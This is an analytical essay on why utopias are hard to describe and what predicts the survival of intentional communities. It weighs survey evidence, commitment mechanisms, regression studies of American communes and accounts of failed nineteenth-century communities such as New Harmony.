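Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) is partly about how hard it is to describe a utopia. The narrator tries to describe a joyful city, admits that she can't suit everyone, and invites readers to fill in the details. She then asks whether they believe in it and, assuming they don't, adds that the whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. Engelsberg Ideas takes the moral to be that perfection always requires a sacrifice. The story could equally be about its readers, who find a happy city credible only when something is terribly wrong with it.

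### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, went looking for an academic field that studied what a much better society might be like. He found mostly literary critics, many of whom used "utopian" as an insult. According to Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, descriptions of utopia put people off in three ways:

- They sound *dull*, because people get much of life's meaning, and a lot of their humour and friendship, from conflict and difficulty.
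- They sound *homogeneous*, because a writer has to describe particular ways of living, and any one of these appeals to only a small part of the population.
- They sound *alien*, because readers value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, and notice when these are missing.

Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Its characters work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis or whatever else they like. Almost everything in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement on ordinary life, but Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. Details such as the community's collective child-rearing and its disapproval of anyone who says thank you make the impression worse.

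The third complaint applies to any large change, good or bad. Karnofsky thinks our world would sound like a horrible dystopia to most people of a thousand years ago, though it is probably much better than theirs. Yudkowsky goes further in *Eutopia is Scary*, where "eutopia" means a truly good place. He argues that a good future ought to frighten people from the past, and that a reassuring one is probably dull. So discomfort at a strange society is poor evidence that it would be bad, and no evidence that it would be good.

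Karnofsky also collected the most appealing utopias he could find, wrote some of his own, and asked several hundred people online to rate them on a five-point scale. None reached an average of 4. The highest-rated description was based on freedom and included the sentence "If you aren't interfering with someone else's life, you can do whatever you want." People in this world can buy and sell anything and choose their own activities and their children's education. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they want, and everyone feels happy and has strong friendships. A utopia centred on government "performed horribly", which surprised Karnofsky because most of the respondents were on the political left.

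The winning text has an unfair advantage because it states that everybody is happy. But a version that left out the happiness and wealth still came third, so the freedom seems to have added to its appeal. Even that version may have implied wealth, because people who can do whatever they want presumably aren't short of money.

A description can also average below 4 when most readers like it. If 20% of readers rate it 5, 60% rate it 4 and 20% rate it 2, the average is only 3.8, although 80% like it. Whether good futures seem rare also depends a good deal on where we set the bar. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, quoted by Burrow (2024) in *The Low Bar*, thinks that the bar for calling a future utopian "has got really low", so that a future would clear it merely by avoiding extinction and serving future generations. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a far higher bar because they compare every future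 with the best feasible one, a comparison nobody in the survey was making.

The most informative result comes from Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia*, where single features scored much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each averaged at least 4.5. Orwell had noticed the same thing about Wells, whose readers wanted each of his reforms but disliked the world that contained them all.

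A supporter of the conjunctive view could say they would expect this pattern, because each feature is necessary and none is sufficient, but it can also appear when good societies are plentiful. If societies differed in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether most people live in cities, there would be 1,024 possible societies. If each reader insisted on getting their way on two of the ten, chosen at random, and didn't mind about the rest, every reader would be content in 256 of the societies, a quarter of the total. Yet about three-quarters of readers would reject whichever one an author described, because the author has to settle all ten features and each choice puts off some readers.

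One way around this is to let people choose. Karnofsky imagines a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without problems like disease and hunger, and another to a life of constant pleasure. The other two lead to societies of artists, players and scientists, one calmer and less jealous than the other. People can arrange to come back and try another door, and anyone can design a new one. Karnofsky finds none of the four worlds fully satisfying but thinks the whole arrangement might be. It resembles Nozick's framework and, as a description of utopia, has the same weakness, because readers can approve of the choice without being able to picture any life they would lead there.

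The economist Robin Hanson has a less flattering explanation. In a passage quoted in Karnofsky's *Utopia links*, he argues that people's allegiance to peace, justice and comfort for all is "paper thin", because they really crave a fight they expect to win, mostly at other people's expense. If he is even partly right, some of what readers miss in a utopia is something a good society should do without. Their boredom would then reflect their tastes and would not count against the society.

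### Concrete and sublime utopias

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks most utopias are too modest. He calls a utopia *concrete* if it describes a specific way of life on a human scale, usually with a few changes to property, politics or sex. A *sublime* utopia emphasises how far the best future would exceed our understanding. For example, a heaven where angels sing hymns and families reunite is concrete, while eternal union with God in perfect love is sublime.

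Concrete utopias risk underestimating how much better life could be. Carlsmith borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines apes wondering whether to evolve into humans and listing unlimited bananas as an advantage. The apes would be right about the bananas but would miss nearly every other advantage. Sublime utopias avoid this mistake but tend to give the reader nothing to want. To solve this, Carlsmith starts from the best moments people have already had, such as moments of love or intense beauty, and imagines going much further in the same direction. He thinks these moments show that life can be at least that good, and that it would be strange if human brains had happened to reach the limit of how good it can be.

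Carlsmith concludes that our inability to describe a perfect society is very weak evidence about how good a society could be. This seems right, but it doesn't help everyone who defends an easygoing view. If the best futures are as far beyond ordinary happiness as he believes, a peaceful, comfortable society that we can imagine may have only a small fraction of their value. His argument makes a wonderful future more believable, but it makes "at least half as good as the best" harder to achieve. The best moments in a person's life don't show how likely either is, because a few minutes of joy are little evidence about how to organise a civilisation.

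### What people ask for

Most utopias are based on the assumption that people want as much of a good thing as they can get. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues tested this in 2018. In two studies, of 2,392 and 6,239 people, they asked participants in many countries to suppose they could have whatever they wanted, and then to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem and intelligence, and their ideal lifespan.

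Many people's ideals were surprisingly modest. The typical ideal lifespan was about 90 years, and it rose only to 120 when people imagined they could take a pill that guaranteed eternal youth. The typical ideal IQ was about 130, which is high but well short of genius. People in cultures that emphasise balance, change and contradiction, such as those of China and Japan, wanted less of every good for themselves than people elsewhere did. The two groups did not differ in this way when asked about an ideal society.

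These answers help explain why a world of endless bliss sounds alien to so many people. They also suggest that readers disagree more about their own lives than about society. But the answers may reflect what people are used to. Someone who gives 90 as their ideal lifespan today might well want another ten years when they reach 89. The answers also don't measure how much worse off a person would be with a little more or less than their ideal.

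In a 2017 review of research, the psychologists Hans Alves, Alex Koch and Christian Unkelbach argue that good things are more alike than bad ones. In some of the experiments they reviewed, participants arranged words on a computer screen so that words with similar meanings were close together. The participants put positive words closer together than negative ones. The psychologists explain that many qualities are good only in a middle range and bad when there is too little or too much of them. A room can be too cold or too hot, and a person can be too shy or too pushy.

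This is Aristotle's mean again, but it is weaker evidence for a narrow target than it first appears, because good things can be very similar to one another and also very common. With five such qualities, each of which can be too low, right or too high, there are 243 combinations. Only one is right on everything, while 32 are wrong on everything, each in a different way. But if each quality is independently in the right range 90% of the time, the one fully right combination occurs in 59% of cases. Alves, Koch and Unkelbach think that people meet more good than bad in everyday life, and that the bad is merely more varied.

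The finding is more useful for explaining why utopias are boring. If people have fewer distinct ideas and words for what is good than for what is bad, writers who describe happiness will tend to repeat each other, as Orwell's preachers did. But the finding concerns how people judge words, people and everyday experiences, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the proportion of good civilisations.

### Weighing the explanations

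There are at least four explanations for why utopias disappoint, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Few societies are good | Utopias disappoint in every form, and people who try living in them are disappointed too |
| Stories need conflict | Plain descriptions do better than novels, and novels do better when they include some trouble |
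| One description imposes one way of life | Utopias that offer a choice do best, and each added detail loses some readers |
| Readers disagree | Most utopias have some firm admirers, and different groups prefer different ones |

Stories' need for conflict is clearly part of the explanation. Karnofsky thinks that the most successful utopias today are probably *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which get most of their action from clashes with hostile societies. Ada Palmer's *Terra Ignota* novels, which Engelsberg Ideas recommends, are set in a rich and mostly free world that still has rigged elections and failed marriages. The conflict needn't involve much suffering. Karnofsky suggests *The Great British Baking Show* as a glimpse of a good world, because its contestants care a lot about winning and nobody will go hungry if they lose. But the texts in his survey had no plot and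 still scored below 4, so the need for conflict can't be the whole explanation.

The survey is the best support for the third explanation, since the description that let people choose their own lives ranked first. This evidence would be stronger if Karnofsky had varied only the amount of choice. His freedom-based and government-based descriptions also differed in their politics, and people may simply have disliked the idea of officials running things.

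There is plenty of evidence that readers disagree. Morris hated the future that Bellamy's admirers were campaigning for. Psychologists found that most of the utopian visions of ordinary people in Australia, China, Britain and the United States fell into four groups, which they called modern green, primitivist, futurist and religious. The mix varied by country. A few people reject the question. In Scientific American's *Visions of a Better World*, the physicist David Deutsch says he opposes utopianism because progress comes only through piecemeal improvements. A student in Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?* wanted to keep some conflict because debates are entertaining.

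The disagreement has limits, since there are only four broad visions. It would be useful to know how each person in Karnofsky's survey rated their own favourite. If most favourites scored close to 5, differences in taste would explain the low averages. Scores of 3 even for favourites would support the explanation that few societies are good, or at least suggest that the descriptions were poorly written.

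The first explanation fits the evidence but adds little, because the other three would produce nearly the same failures even if good societies were common. The strongest support for a conjunctive view comes from the features that almost everybody wanted, such as an end to hunger and violence. These may well be on every list of conditions for a good society. But there are few of them, they mostly describe the absence of some evil, as Popper would have expected, and they leave nearly everything else about a society open.

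Dystopias are much easier to write than utopias, because a writer needs only one vivid evil, such as constant surveillance, to make a society horrible, and doesn't have to get anything else right. Yudkowsky's imaginary minds with one missing value work in the same way. One terrible thing can indeed spoil a life that is otherwise good. But how easily we can describe something is no guide to how often it happens. A plane crash makes a more gripping story than a safe landing, and nearly all planes land safely. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is probably the most convincing dystopia ever written, and very few possible societies are much like it.

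### Recognising a good life

People often recognise things they can't specify. Someone can know that a friendship is good without being able to list everything that makes it so. Machines can now do something similar with human values, learning them from examples rather than from a list. If recognising good societies is much easier than describing them, people could reach one by trying small changes and keeping those they like, even though nobody could have described it in advance.

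Karnofsky thinks this is how the world has improved so far. Much of modern life would horrify a visitor from 300 years ago, but someone who lived through the changes one at a time might not mind. His example is sex, which many people now treat about as casually as the characters in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel that readers in 1932 found shocking. Unlike the characters in the novel, people who want to be monogamous still can be, because the change came gradually and not everyone had to make it.

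People can misjudge a society even when they live in it. Huxley's characters think their world is wonderful because the state has bred and trained them to. Historically, many contented people have seen nothing wrong with slavery. Small changes can also add up to a society that its earlier members would have had good reason to reject, and its later members may no longer be able to see why. So people's approval of their own society is better evidence that it is good when they know about other ways of living and are free to leave, and when the people it treats worst have a say.

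Even so, people learn things from living in a place that no description can tell them. After a week at Chautauqua, James knew how its music sounded and what its company was like, and he went wrong only when he tried to sum it up from outside. Someone who has lived in a community for ten years knows much more, including whether the work is bearable and what happens to members who complain.

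## How long do intentional communities last, and what predicts survival?

Most secular communes in nineteenth-century America closed within ten years. Religious communes usually lasted longer. Sociologists have tried to explain the difference since the 1960s, and their studies come closer than anything else to a statistical test of whether communal life requires many conditions to hold at once.

### The nineteenth-century record

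*Religion and the Survival of Utopian Communities* (Stephan and Stephan, 1973) covers all 143 communities with readily available records that began between 1776 and 1900 in what is now the contiguous United States. According to a summary in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006), 63% of the religious communities were still going after ten years, compared with only 17% of the secular ones. If the risk of closing was the same every year, about 4.5% of religious communities and 16% of secular ones closed annually. Communities where every member practised a single faith tended to last longer than those that favoured several religions or had none.

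Religious communes also lasted longer than secular ones in other counts. Robert Hine studied 17 communes in California and found an average life of 20 years for religious ones and 10 for secular ones. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared a larger set from the nineteenth century, and the biologist David Sloan Wilson gives Sosis's averages as 25.3 years for religious communes and 6.4 for secular ones. Averages like these depend heavily on a few long-lived communes. If nine communes last five years each and a tenth lasts two hundred, the average is 24.5 years.

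Bader and his co-authors describe a theory by Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge that explains the gap by the rewards members expect. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad harvest doesn't show that they chose wrongly. Members of a secular commune hoped for a better life now, and they can compare what they got with life outside. Religious communes also have a doctrine that settles who is in charge, which secular communes have to keep arguing about.

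All these survival rates are probably too high, because groups that broke up within months left few records for historians to find. It's harder to say whether missing records also exaggerate the gap between religious and secular communes. They would if short-lived religious groups joined ordinary churches without leaving a record, while short-lived socialist groups left newspapers.

### Commitment mechanisms

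The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter thought that what a commune required of its members mattered more to its survival than its beliefs. A *commitment mechanism* is a rule or practice, such as giving up property, that makes members invest in a community and gives them more to lose by leaving. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), Kanter distinguished three types of commitment, each produced by two processes. Talking About Organizations' guide to her 1972 book, *Commitment and Community*, lists the six processes.

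| Type of commitment | What keeps members there | Processes that build it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuance | Leaving would cost them too much | Sacrifice (for example, giving up alcohol or sex) and investment (handing over money or property) |
| Cohesion | They are attached to one another | Renunciation (loosening ties to outsiders) and communion (shared work, meals and ritual) |
| Control | They accept the group's rules as right | Mortification (for example, public confession) and transcendence (a sense of belonging to something greater) |

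Kanter applied this scheme to 30 nineteenth-century communes and counted a commune as successful if it lasted at least 25 years, roughly a generation. The successful ones had more of these mechanisms. But Bader and his co-authors point out that every commune in her sample that reached 25 years was also religious, a factor Kanter played down. Because the sample had no long-lived secular communes, it can't show whether the mechanisms would have worked without religion.

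*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig 2019) repeats four more objections to Kanter's study, all from the anthropologist Jonathan Andelson. Kanter didn't ask what people intended by their rules, and she counted mechanisms without measuring how strong each was. She coded a commune that was celibate for part of its history as simply celibate. She also compared communes that lasted 25 years with those that didn't, without checking whether more mechanisms went with more years, so a commune that closed after 24 years counted the same as one that closed after six months.

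John Hall reanalysed Kanter's data in 1988 and found two "pathways" to commitment, a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers. Many of the famous long-lived communes had both, because they began as German-speaking sects that emigrated together. People who share a language their neighbours don't speak have an extra reason to stay, whatever they think of the rules.

A larger study suggests that communes can also demand too much of their members. *The Success of American Communes* (Thies 2000) analysed 281 communes that began between 1683 and 1937. An index of commitment predicted success, as Kanter would expect, and so did belonging to a pietist sect (one that stressed personal devotion). But communes also did better if they allowed some private property. The Harmony Society, a German sect that had 1,000 members by 1817, held its land and goods in common but let members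 keep household gardens. Thies concludes that communes benefit from making some concessions to self-interest.

Hugh Gardner's 1978 study of hippie-era communes suggests something similar. Communes that required more commitment overall did better, but those that shared more of their goods had shorter lives. So "commitment" may cover more than one cause. Getting up at five to milk the cows and giving up savings are both sacrifices, but they could have opposite effects on whether someone stays.

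### Why costly rules might work only for believers

Economists expect communes to attract *free riders*, people who share the benefits but avoid the chores. If everyone gets an equal share however little they work, the laziest members gain most from joining. Laurence Iannaccone argued that strange and demanding rules about dress, diet or sex could solve this by putting off anyone who isn't sincere. This is the idea behind *costly signalling*, in which a signal is trustworthy because it would be too burdensome to fake.

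A rule, however strict, separates free riders from sincere members only if it burdens the free riders more. Suppose that living in a commune brings each person benefits worth 10 units. Three hours of daily prayer are a burden of 4 units to a believer, because she thinks she is talking to God, and 12 to an unbeliever, because he is bored, so she stays and he leaves. If a secular commune instead bans alcohol, and the ban burdens everyone equally, then everyone stays when the burden is 4 units, including the free riders, and everyone leaves when it is 12.

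Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They recorded the taboos and rituals each imposed, such as wearing uniform clothing, abstaining from alcohol, limiting contact with outsiders and giving up possessions. Religious communes with more of these requirements lasted longer, but extra requirements made no clear difference among secular communes. We would expect this from the example above, although Sosis and Bressler say only that their results support "aspects" of the theory.

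A long life could also be the cause, rather than the result, of a commune's longer list of known rules. Historians know more about communes that lasted, and those communes had more time to invent rules. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the difference between religious and secular communes, which is a point in favour of the theory.

Recent laboratory evidence is mixed. Researchers at LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory that runs experiments on religion, studied more than 2,200 people in three experiments. When participants had to decide quickly, demanding signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones fairly well but didn't consistently predict who would cooperate afterwards. When participants had time to think, the cooperative ones tended to choose undemanding signals, and these better predicted how people behaved in a later game about contributing to a common fund. The results suggest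 that stricter requirements aren't always better, even for sorting people, but they hardly refute the historical finding, because a few minutes in an experiment are very different from wearing plain clothes for twenty years.

### American communes from 1995 to 2000

Bader, Mencken and Parker ran the most informative modern study. They started from directories published by the Fellowship for Intentional Community, an American umbrella organisation. The directories list any nonviolent group that calls itself a community and lets its members leave. The groups ranged from vegetarians in a city loft to Christian farmers.

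They looked for 550 communes from the 1995 directory in the 2000 edition, then in newsletters, on the internet and in telephone directories. More than two dozen had moved a short way or changed their names. They wrote to the last known addresses of the 151 communes they still couldn't trace, and 55 replied. They could then account for 454 communes, of which 85, or 19%, had disbanded.

The other 96 communes are a serious gap in the data. If all of them had closed, only 369 of the 550 survived, which lowers the five-year survival rate from 81% to 67%. If all of them were still running, the rate was 85%. The lower half of that range is more likely, since closed communes were unlikely to answer mail, and Bader and colleagues expected that many of the missing communes had closed.

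The table shows how survival varied with the features the directory recorded. The last column gives the factor by which each feature multiplies the *odds* of survival, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of closing. These factors come from a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

| Feature | Survived to 2000 with it | Survived without it | Effect on odds |
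|---|---|---|---|
| Commune owns all its land | 90% | 82% | × 2.5 |
| Religious path | 86% | 78% | × 1.5 |
| Rural location | 86% | 81% | × 2.1 |
| Fee for joining | 88% | 83% | × 2.0 |
| Recognised leader | 86% | 82% | × 0.8 |
| Required income sharing | 83% | 84% | × 0.4 |

Of these six, only land ownership was statistically significant in the regression. A commune that owns its land has no landlord who could sell it or raise the rent, though owning land may also just be a sign of having money. The number of members and the commune's age were also significant. Surviving communes had 21 members on average, compared with 10 for those that closed, and each extra year of age was associated with 8% higher odds of survival. The frequency of shared meals, which many communitarians strongly believe in, was not significant.

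The paper misstates the effect of size when it says that a 1% increase in membership made a commune 60% more likely to survive. The regression used the natural logarithm of membership, so 60% higher odds of survival go with about 2.7 times as many members, such as 41 people instead of 15. A 1% increase in membership raises the odds by about half of one percent, and doubling it raises them by 39%. If the smaller commune has an 80% chance of lasting five years, 60% higher odds give the larger one a chance of about 86%.

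The study failed to detect a direct effect of religion on survival, but that doesn't justify the paper's main conclusion that there is none and that almost everyone before had got this wrong. A religious path multiplied the odds of survival by about 1.8 before the controls were added and by about 1.5 afterwards. Meanwhile the sample fell from 453 communes to 233, because many groups had left some of the directory's questions blank, and probably fewer than forty of those 233 closed. With so few closures, we calculate that the data fit anything from a 30% reduction in the odds to a tripling.

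The regression also left out many of the communes in trouble, because they were more likely to have missing answers. Bader and his co-authors checked the missing answers and thought they were essentially random. But their own figures imply that about 57% of the 72 communes that did not answer the question about land survived, compared with about 86% of those that did.

Holding age constant also creates a problem. The religious communes were on average three and a half years older than the secular ones, and the paper treats this as an advantage they "happened" to have. But if religion helps communes last, religious communes will be older because of it, and comparing only communes of the same age removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. The secular communes had the advantage in land ownership, with 58% owning their land compared with only 37% of the religious ones.

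### Growing older and growing safer

An old commune could be less likely to close than a young one because its members have learned to run it, or because the more fragile communes have already closed. Suppose half of all new communes have a 20% chance of closing each year and the other half have a 2% chance. In the first year, 11% of them close. Ten years later, most of the fragile ones have closed and only about 4% of the remainder close each year, even though no individual commune has become safer.

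In *Paradise Lost*, Kitts (2009) studied American communes from 1609 to 1965 and separated the age of a commune from the age of its design. A new Shaker village, for instance, could follow a design that was already decades old. He found strong evidence that communes became less likely to fold as they matured, then more likely to fold as they decayed. He also found that communes did better once their kind of community was established and familiar, but the evidence that old designs went out of date was weaker.

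The decline of communities in old age fits the history of several celibate sects, which ran out of young members. It also means that the 8% gain per year in the modern data can't continue forever. A regression with a single straight line for age can't capture a risk that first falls and then rises.

The finding about designs matters more for the conjunctive view. If a plan works better once other people have tried it, then some early attempts failed because the plan was new rather than because it was flawed. A founder with an excellent, original idea would still face poor odds, because neighbours, lenders and recruits would never have seen anything like it.

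### Compared with ordinary firms

A 17% chance of lasting ten years is low, but most new businesses don't last that long either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new private business establishments in recent decades have lasted five years, about a third have lasted ten and about a quarter have lasted fifteen. The secular communes of the nineteenth century did worse than these businesses, and the religious ones did much better.

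Many of the communes in the 1995 directory were already well established, so the right comparison is with established firms, not new ones. Rubin, Willis and Ludwig surveyed communities from the same organisation's list two decades later and found an average age of nearly 19 years. Among American business establishments that have lasted ten years, roughly three-quarters last another five. The communes' rate was somewhere between 67% and 85%, so modern communes seem to close about as often as businesses of a similar age.

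The comparison is rough because shops and communes close for different reasons. A retiring owner, for example, may shut a profitable shop. The official figures also count only firms that employ someone, which excludes the flimsiest ventures, while a commune could get into the directory by filling in a form. Still, the survival rates are similar enough that the short lives of communes shouldn't be treated as evidence of a problem peculiar to idealistic projects. About half of new restaurants and hairdressers also close within a few years, and nobody concludes from this that only a tiny fraction of possible restaurants would be good.

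Directories also make communes look more durable than they are, because a list of communes that exist on a given day contains too many long-lived ones. Suppose ten communes start every year, of which eight last two years and two last forty. On any given day, there are 16 short-lived communes and 80 long-lived ones. Five in six communes in a directory would therefore be long-lived, although only one in five of those founded is. The 1995 list has this bias. It also omits traditional monasteries, Hutterite colonies and an estimated 700 communes that declined to appear, often because they disliked publicity or didn't want new members. Some of these omitted communities are probably among the most durable in the country.

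### Whether one missing condition cancels the rest

If a good communal life needs several conditions at once, having most of them should help little. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one feature depends on whether another is present. The next table gives invented chances of survival for a commune that may have any of three helpful features, such as its own land, a common faith and a fair way to settle quarrels.

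| Features the commune has | Each adds to the others | All three are necessary | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| One | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Two | 50% | 5% | 80% |
| All three | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Most of the studies could not be used to distinguish between these columns. If every combination of features is equally common, communes that own their land survive more often than those that don't in all three: 50% against 24% in the first column, 24% against 5% in the second and 80% against 61% in the third. A researcher who looks only at the average effect of owning land would report in each case that it helps, which is compatible with both the conjunctive view and its rival.

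Stephan and Stephan compared communes on one feature. Bader and his co-authors used nine in a regression, assuming that each multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the others are, which is the pattern in the first column. Kanter, Gardner and Thies added up commitment mechanisms into a count or an index. Adding them up makes them substitutes in the total, so a commune without shared ritual can make up for it with a stricter dress code. The old Human Development Index combined health and income the same way.

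Among these researchers, only Sosis and Bressler asked directly whether costly requirements and religion reinforce each other. Their answer gives the conjunctive view some support, since the rules seem to have done little without the faith. But the finding covers only one pair of conditions, which is far from showing that every item on a long list is essential. The secular communes in the study could also exist without the rules.

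Hall's two pathways fit the disjunctive view better. If shared ethnicity and shared belief can each hold a community together, a group that lacks one may survive with the other. However, his evidence comes from the same 30 communes as Kanter's, so it can't support strong conclusions either.

Larger samples would help less than one might hope. Nine features form 36 pairs, and forty closures are too few to estimate 36 interactions, let alone the combinations of three or four features that a conjunctive theory is about. A simpler way to look for a long list of necessary conditions is to check whether any feature is present in every commune that lasts. Religion is in Kanter's sample, but not in the modern one, where 78% of the nonreligious communes whose fate is known lasted the five years.

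### Whether a lasting community is a good one

Everything so far has been about survival, and some commitment mechanisms could help a commune last longer without making it better. A commune that makes leaving harder will keep more of its members, but it will do worse on Nozick's test of whether people who are free to go would choose to stay.

Wagner's *Success in Intentional Communities* (1985) drew attention to the problem of measuring success, and scholars have since suggested judging a commune by its influence, its cohesion or whether it meets its own goals, as well as by how long it lasts. The members of Dancing Rabbit, an ecovillage in Missouri, set out to do less damage to the environment, and they use about a tenth as much electricity and water as the average American. That would have been an achievement even if the village had closed after ten years. But meeting its own goals is a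 poor test of a community whose goals are bad, such as a sect that aims at total obedience.

Rubin and colleagues propose measuring satisfaction instead. They sent a survey to more than 1,400 communities and got 215 usable responses, mostly from one representative per community. The representatives rated how their community made decisions on 13 statements, such as whether the process was fair and whether it had caused a lot of struggle. The average score was 6.7 out of 10.

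Neither a community's age nor its number of commitment mechanisms, Kanter's two main concerns, predicted its satisfaction score. Communities that had no leader and treated members as equals in decisions scored about 0.9 points higher. Those where at least three-quarters of the members were white scored about 0.6 points lower. A shared religion made no significant difference.

The result about equality is weaker than it looks. Two of the 13 statements were that the decision process "involves everyone" and that it "excludes some voices", so a community of equals gets a higher score almost by definition. All the features together explained only 11% of the variation. The representative who answers an 80-question survey for the group is also probably not one of its unhappiest members.

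More interestingly, satisfaction was not linked to a community's age. If unhappy communities closed sooner, the older ones should be happier on average. Perhaps communities become less satisfied as they age, which would hide the effect, or perhaps how people feel about their meetings has little to do with whether the community survives. Either way, this is direct evidence, though from a small and self-selected group, that longer-lasting communities need not be better to live in.

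Equality and survival may conflict. In a study of nineteenth-century American utopias that concentrated on Oneida and the Shakers, the sociologist T. P. Schwartz found that these communities were often quite successful at removing differences of rank, at least for a while. But what made them equal often worked against what kept them going, so ranking them by how long they lasted would tend to favor the less equal ones.

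Short-lived communes can also be worth having. The Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017) questions Kanter's 25-year test partly because former members of communes that closed early often valued their time there. In a 1986 paper subtitled "Beyond Success and Failure", the historian Donald Pitzer argued that communal living is often one stage in the growth of a movement, useful when the movement is young or under threat. The University of Southern Indiana's *Donald E. Pitzer's Developmental Communalism Bibliography* (2019) lists it as the first full paper on his theory. If a group shared everything for ten years, became established and then went back to separate houses and bank accounts, it would count as a failure in every survival table.

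## Do communities fail in many ways or in a few?

Survival tables record when a community closed but not why. On the conjunctive view, different communities should have closed for different reasons. If the same few problems keep recurring, a founder who dealt with them could expect to do much better than average.

### What Macdonald collected

A. J. Macdonald, a Scottish printer who admired the socialist Robert Owen, moved to the United States in 1842 and spent the rest of his life studying communities. He visited those he could reach, including the sites of communities that had ended, and sent former members a list of 21 questions, one of which was when and why the community broke up. He died of cholera in 1854 before he could publish. His 747 pages of notes became a main source for *History of American Socialisms* (1870) by John Humphrey Noyes, who led the Oneida Community, a religious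 commune in New York State.

Noyes set aside the old religious sects, the foreign colonies and the spiritualist groups, which left 45 communities from two waves. Eleven began around 1826, after Owen toured the country. The other 34 date from the 1840s, when American reformers took up the ideas of Charles Fourier, a French writer who proposed living in large cooperatives called phalanxes. Noyes gives durations for 31 of the 45. Twelve lasted less than a year, another six lasted less than two years, and only two reached ten years. Those two are about 6% of the 31, well below the 17% that Stephan and Stephan found for secular communities. The difference is probably because Macdonald traced groups that had barely started.

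Near the end of the book, Noyes reviews what members and observers thought had gone wrong in 26 communities (counting the reformer Josiah Warren's several experiments as one). The table sorts their complaints into five kinds. One community can appear in several rows, and some accounts are so vague that another reader would get slightly different totals.

| Complaint | Communities (of 26) | Example |
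|---|---|---|
| Quarrels or distrust | 17 | Bloomfield's members fell out over land titles |
| Idle, selfish, dishonest or unsuitable members | 14 | Young men at Sylvania wasted the early supplies |
| Lack of knowledge or preparation | 6 | Clarkson's members had no plan except to escape their old lives |
| Bad or dishonest management | 5 | Alphadelphia's officers made bad bargains |
| Lack of money | 3 | Jefferson County's members had far too little capital |

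All but one of the 26 communities appear in at least one of the first two rows. Yellow Springs in Ohio is an example of how idleness and quarrels could make each other worse. Between 75 and 100 families, many of them educated and well off, joined in the 1820s and agreed to value everyone's labour equally. Musicians soon refused to work in the fields because they thought their music was as necessary as bread. Mechanics, whose work earned two dollars a day for the common fund, wanted to work half as long as the farmers, whose work earned one. The community broke up within a year.

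Noyes concluded that "general depravity" was to blame nearly everywhere, and that only earnest religion could overcome it. But his data suggest that money mattered more than the complaints imply. His list of communities gives the debts of seven, from $2,400 to $40,000, and describes five others as heavily in debt. It gives debt as the cause of the Prairie Home Community's breakup, while his later review gives loose organisation and a lack of trust. The review omits Kendal, another Ohio community, where a fever killed seven heads of families while the land's sellers were demanding payment. A former member who described these events still believed in communal living.

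The notes probably omit some troubles. Noyes was astonished that the accounts of Owen's and Fourier's followers mentioned no quarrels about love, although men and women had lived crowded together, sometimes in log cabins. He also didn't check whether the communities that lasted had as many idlers and quarrels as the ones that closed. Members of the Wisconsin Phalanx scolded each other for six years and then, according to one observer, broke up because their land had become valuable and they wanted to sell it. Their breakup may not have been a failure.

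### New Harmony

Owen had made his name by running a cotton-mill village in Scotland, where he improved his workers' lives and still earned a profit. In 1825 he bought an existing village in Indiana, with about 30,000 acres, from the Harmony Society for $150,000. That April he told the settlers he had come "to introduce an entire new State of society" (quoted in Pears, *New Harmony*).

Owen had invited the "industrious and well disposed of all nations", and left people to judge for themselves whether they qualified. About 800 arrived within six weeks. He then left a committee in charge and went to Europe until the following January. Noyes counts seven constitutions in 17 months.

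| Date | Who governed New Harmony |
|---|---|
| April 1825 | A committee, for a trial period meant to last three years |
| January 1826 | A council of six, answerable to the members |
| By March 1826 | Owen alone, at the members' request |
| April 1826 | Owen, with a core of 25 who admitted new members subject to his veto |
| May 1826 | Four separate societies, trading with each other in paper money |
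| August 1826 | Three "dictators", after a meeting abolished all other offices |
| September 1826 | Owen and four people he would choose each year |

The village had a band, weekly balls and free schooling for 130 children, but Macdonald found that it made a surplus of only two products, soap and glue. GEO's *Why Intentional Communities Fail* cites the historian Yaacov Oved, who thought the only prosperous business was the hotel, where curious visitors stayed. Owen paid the losses himself, and members were shocked when he showed them the accounts. By January 1827 he was selling off the property, and in June he said goodbye.

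The people who were there, or who knew them, disagreed about the cause:

- Macdonald put much of the blame on Owen's absence in the first year.
- Owen's son Robert thought that members lacked practical experience, trust in each other and agreement about what to do.
- A resident named Samson blamed a swindler called Taylor, who won Owen's confidence and opened a distillery.
- Paul Brown complained that the property never really became common, because Owen and his partners kept hold of it.
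- Josiah Warren blamed the attempt to share property in the first place.

Most of these explanations match what the speaker already believed or came to preach. Brown says in *Twelve Months in New Harmony* (1827) that he had believed for years that common ownership was the only fair way to live. Warren saw the same events, drew the opposite lesson, and went on to advocate "individual sovereignty". When Noyes asked his followers at Oneida why New Harmony had failed, several said it had lacked religion.

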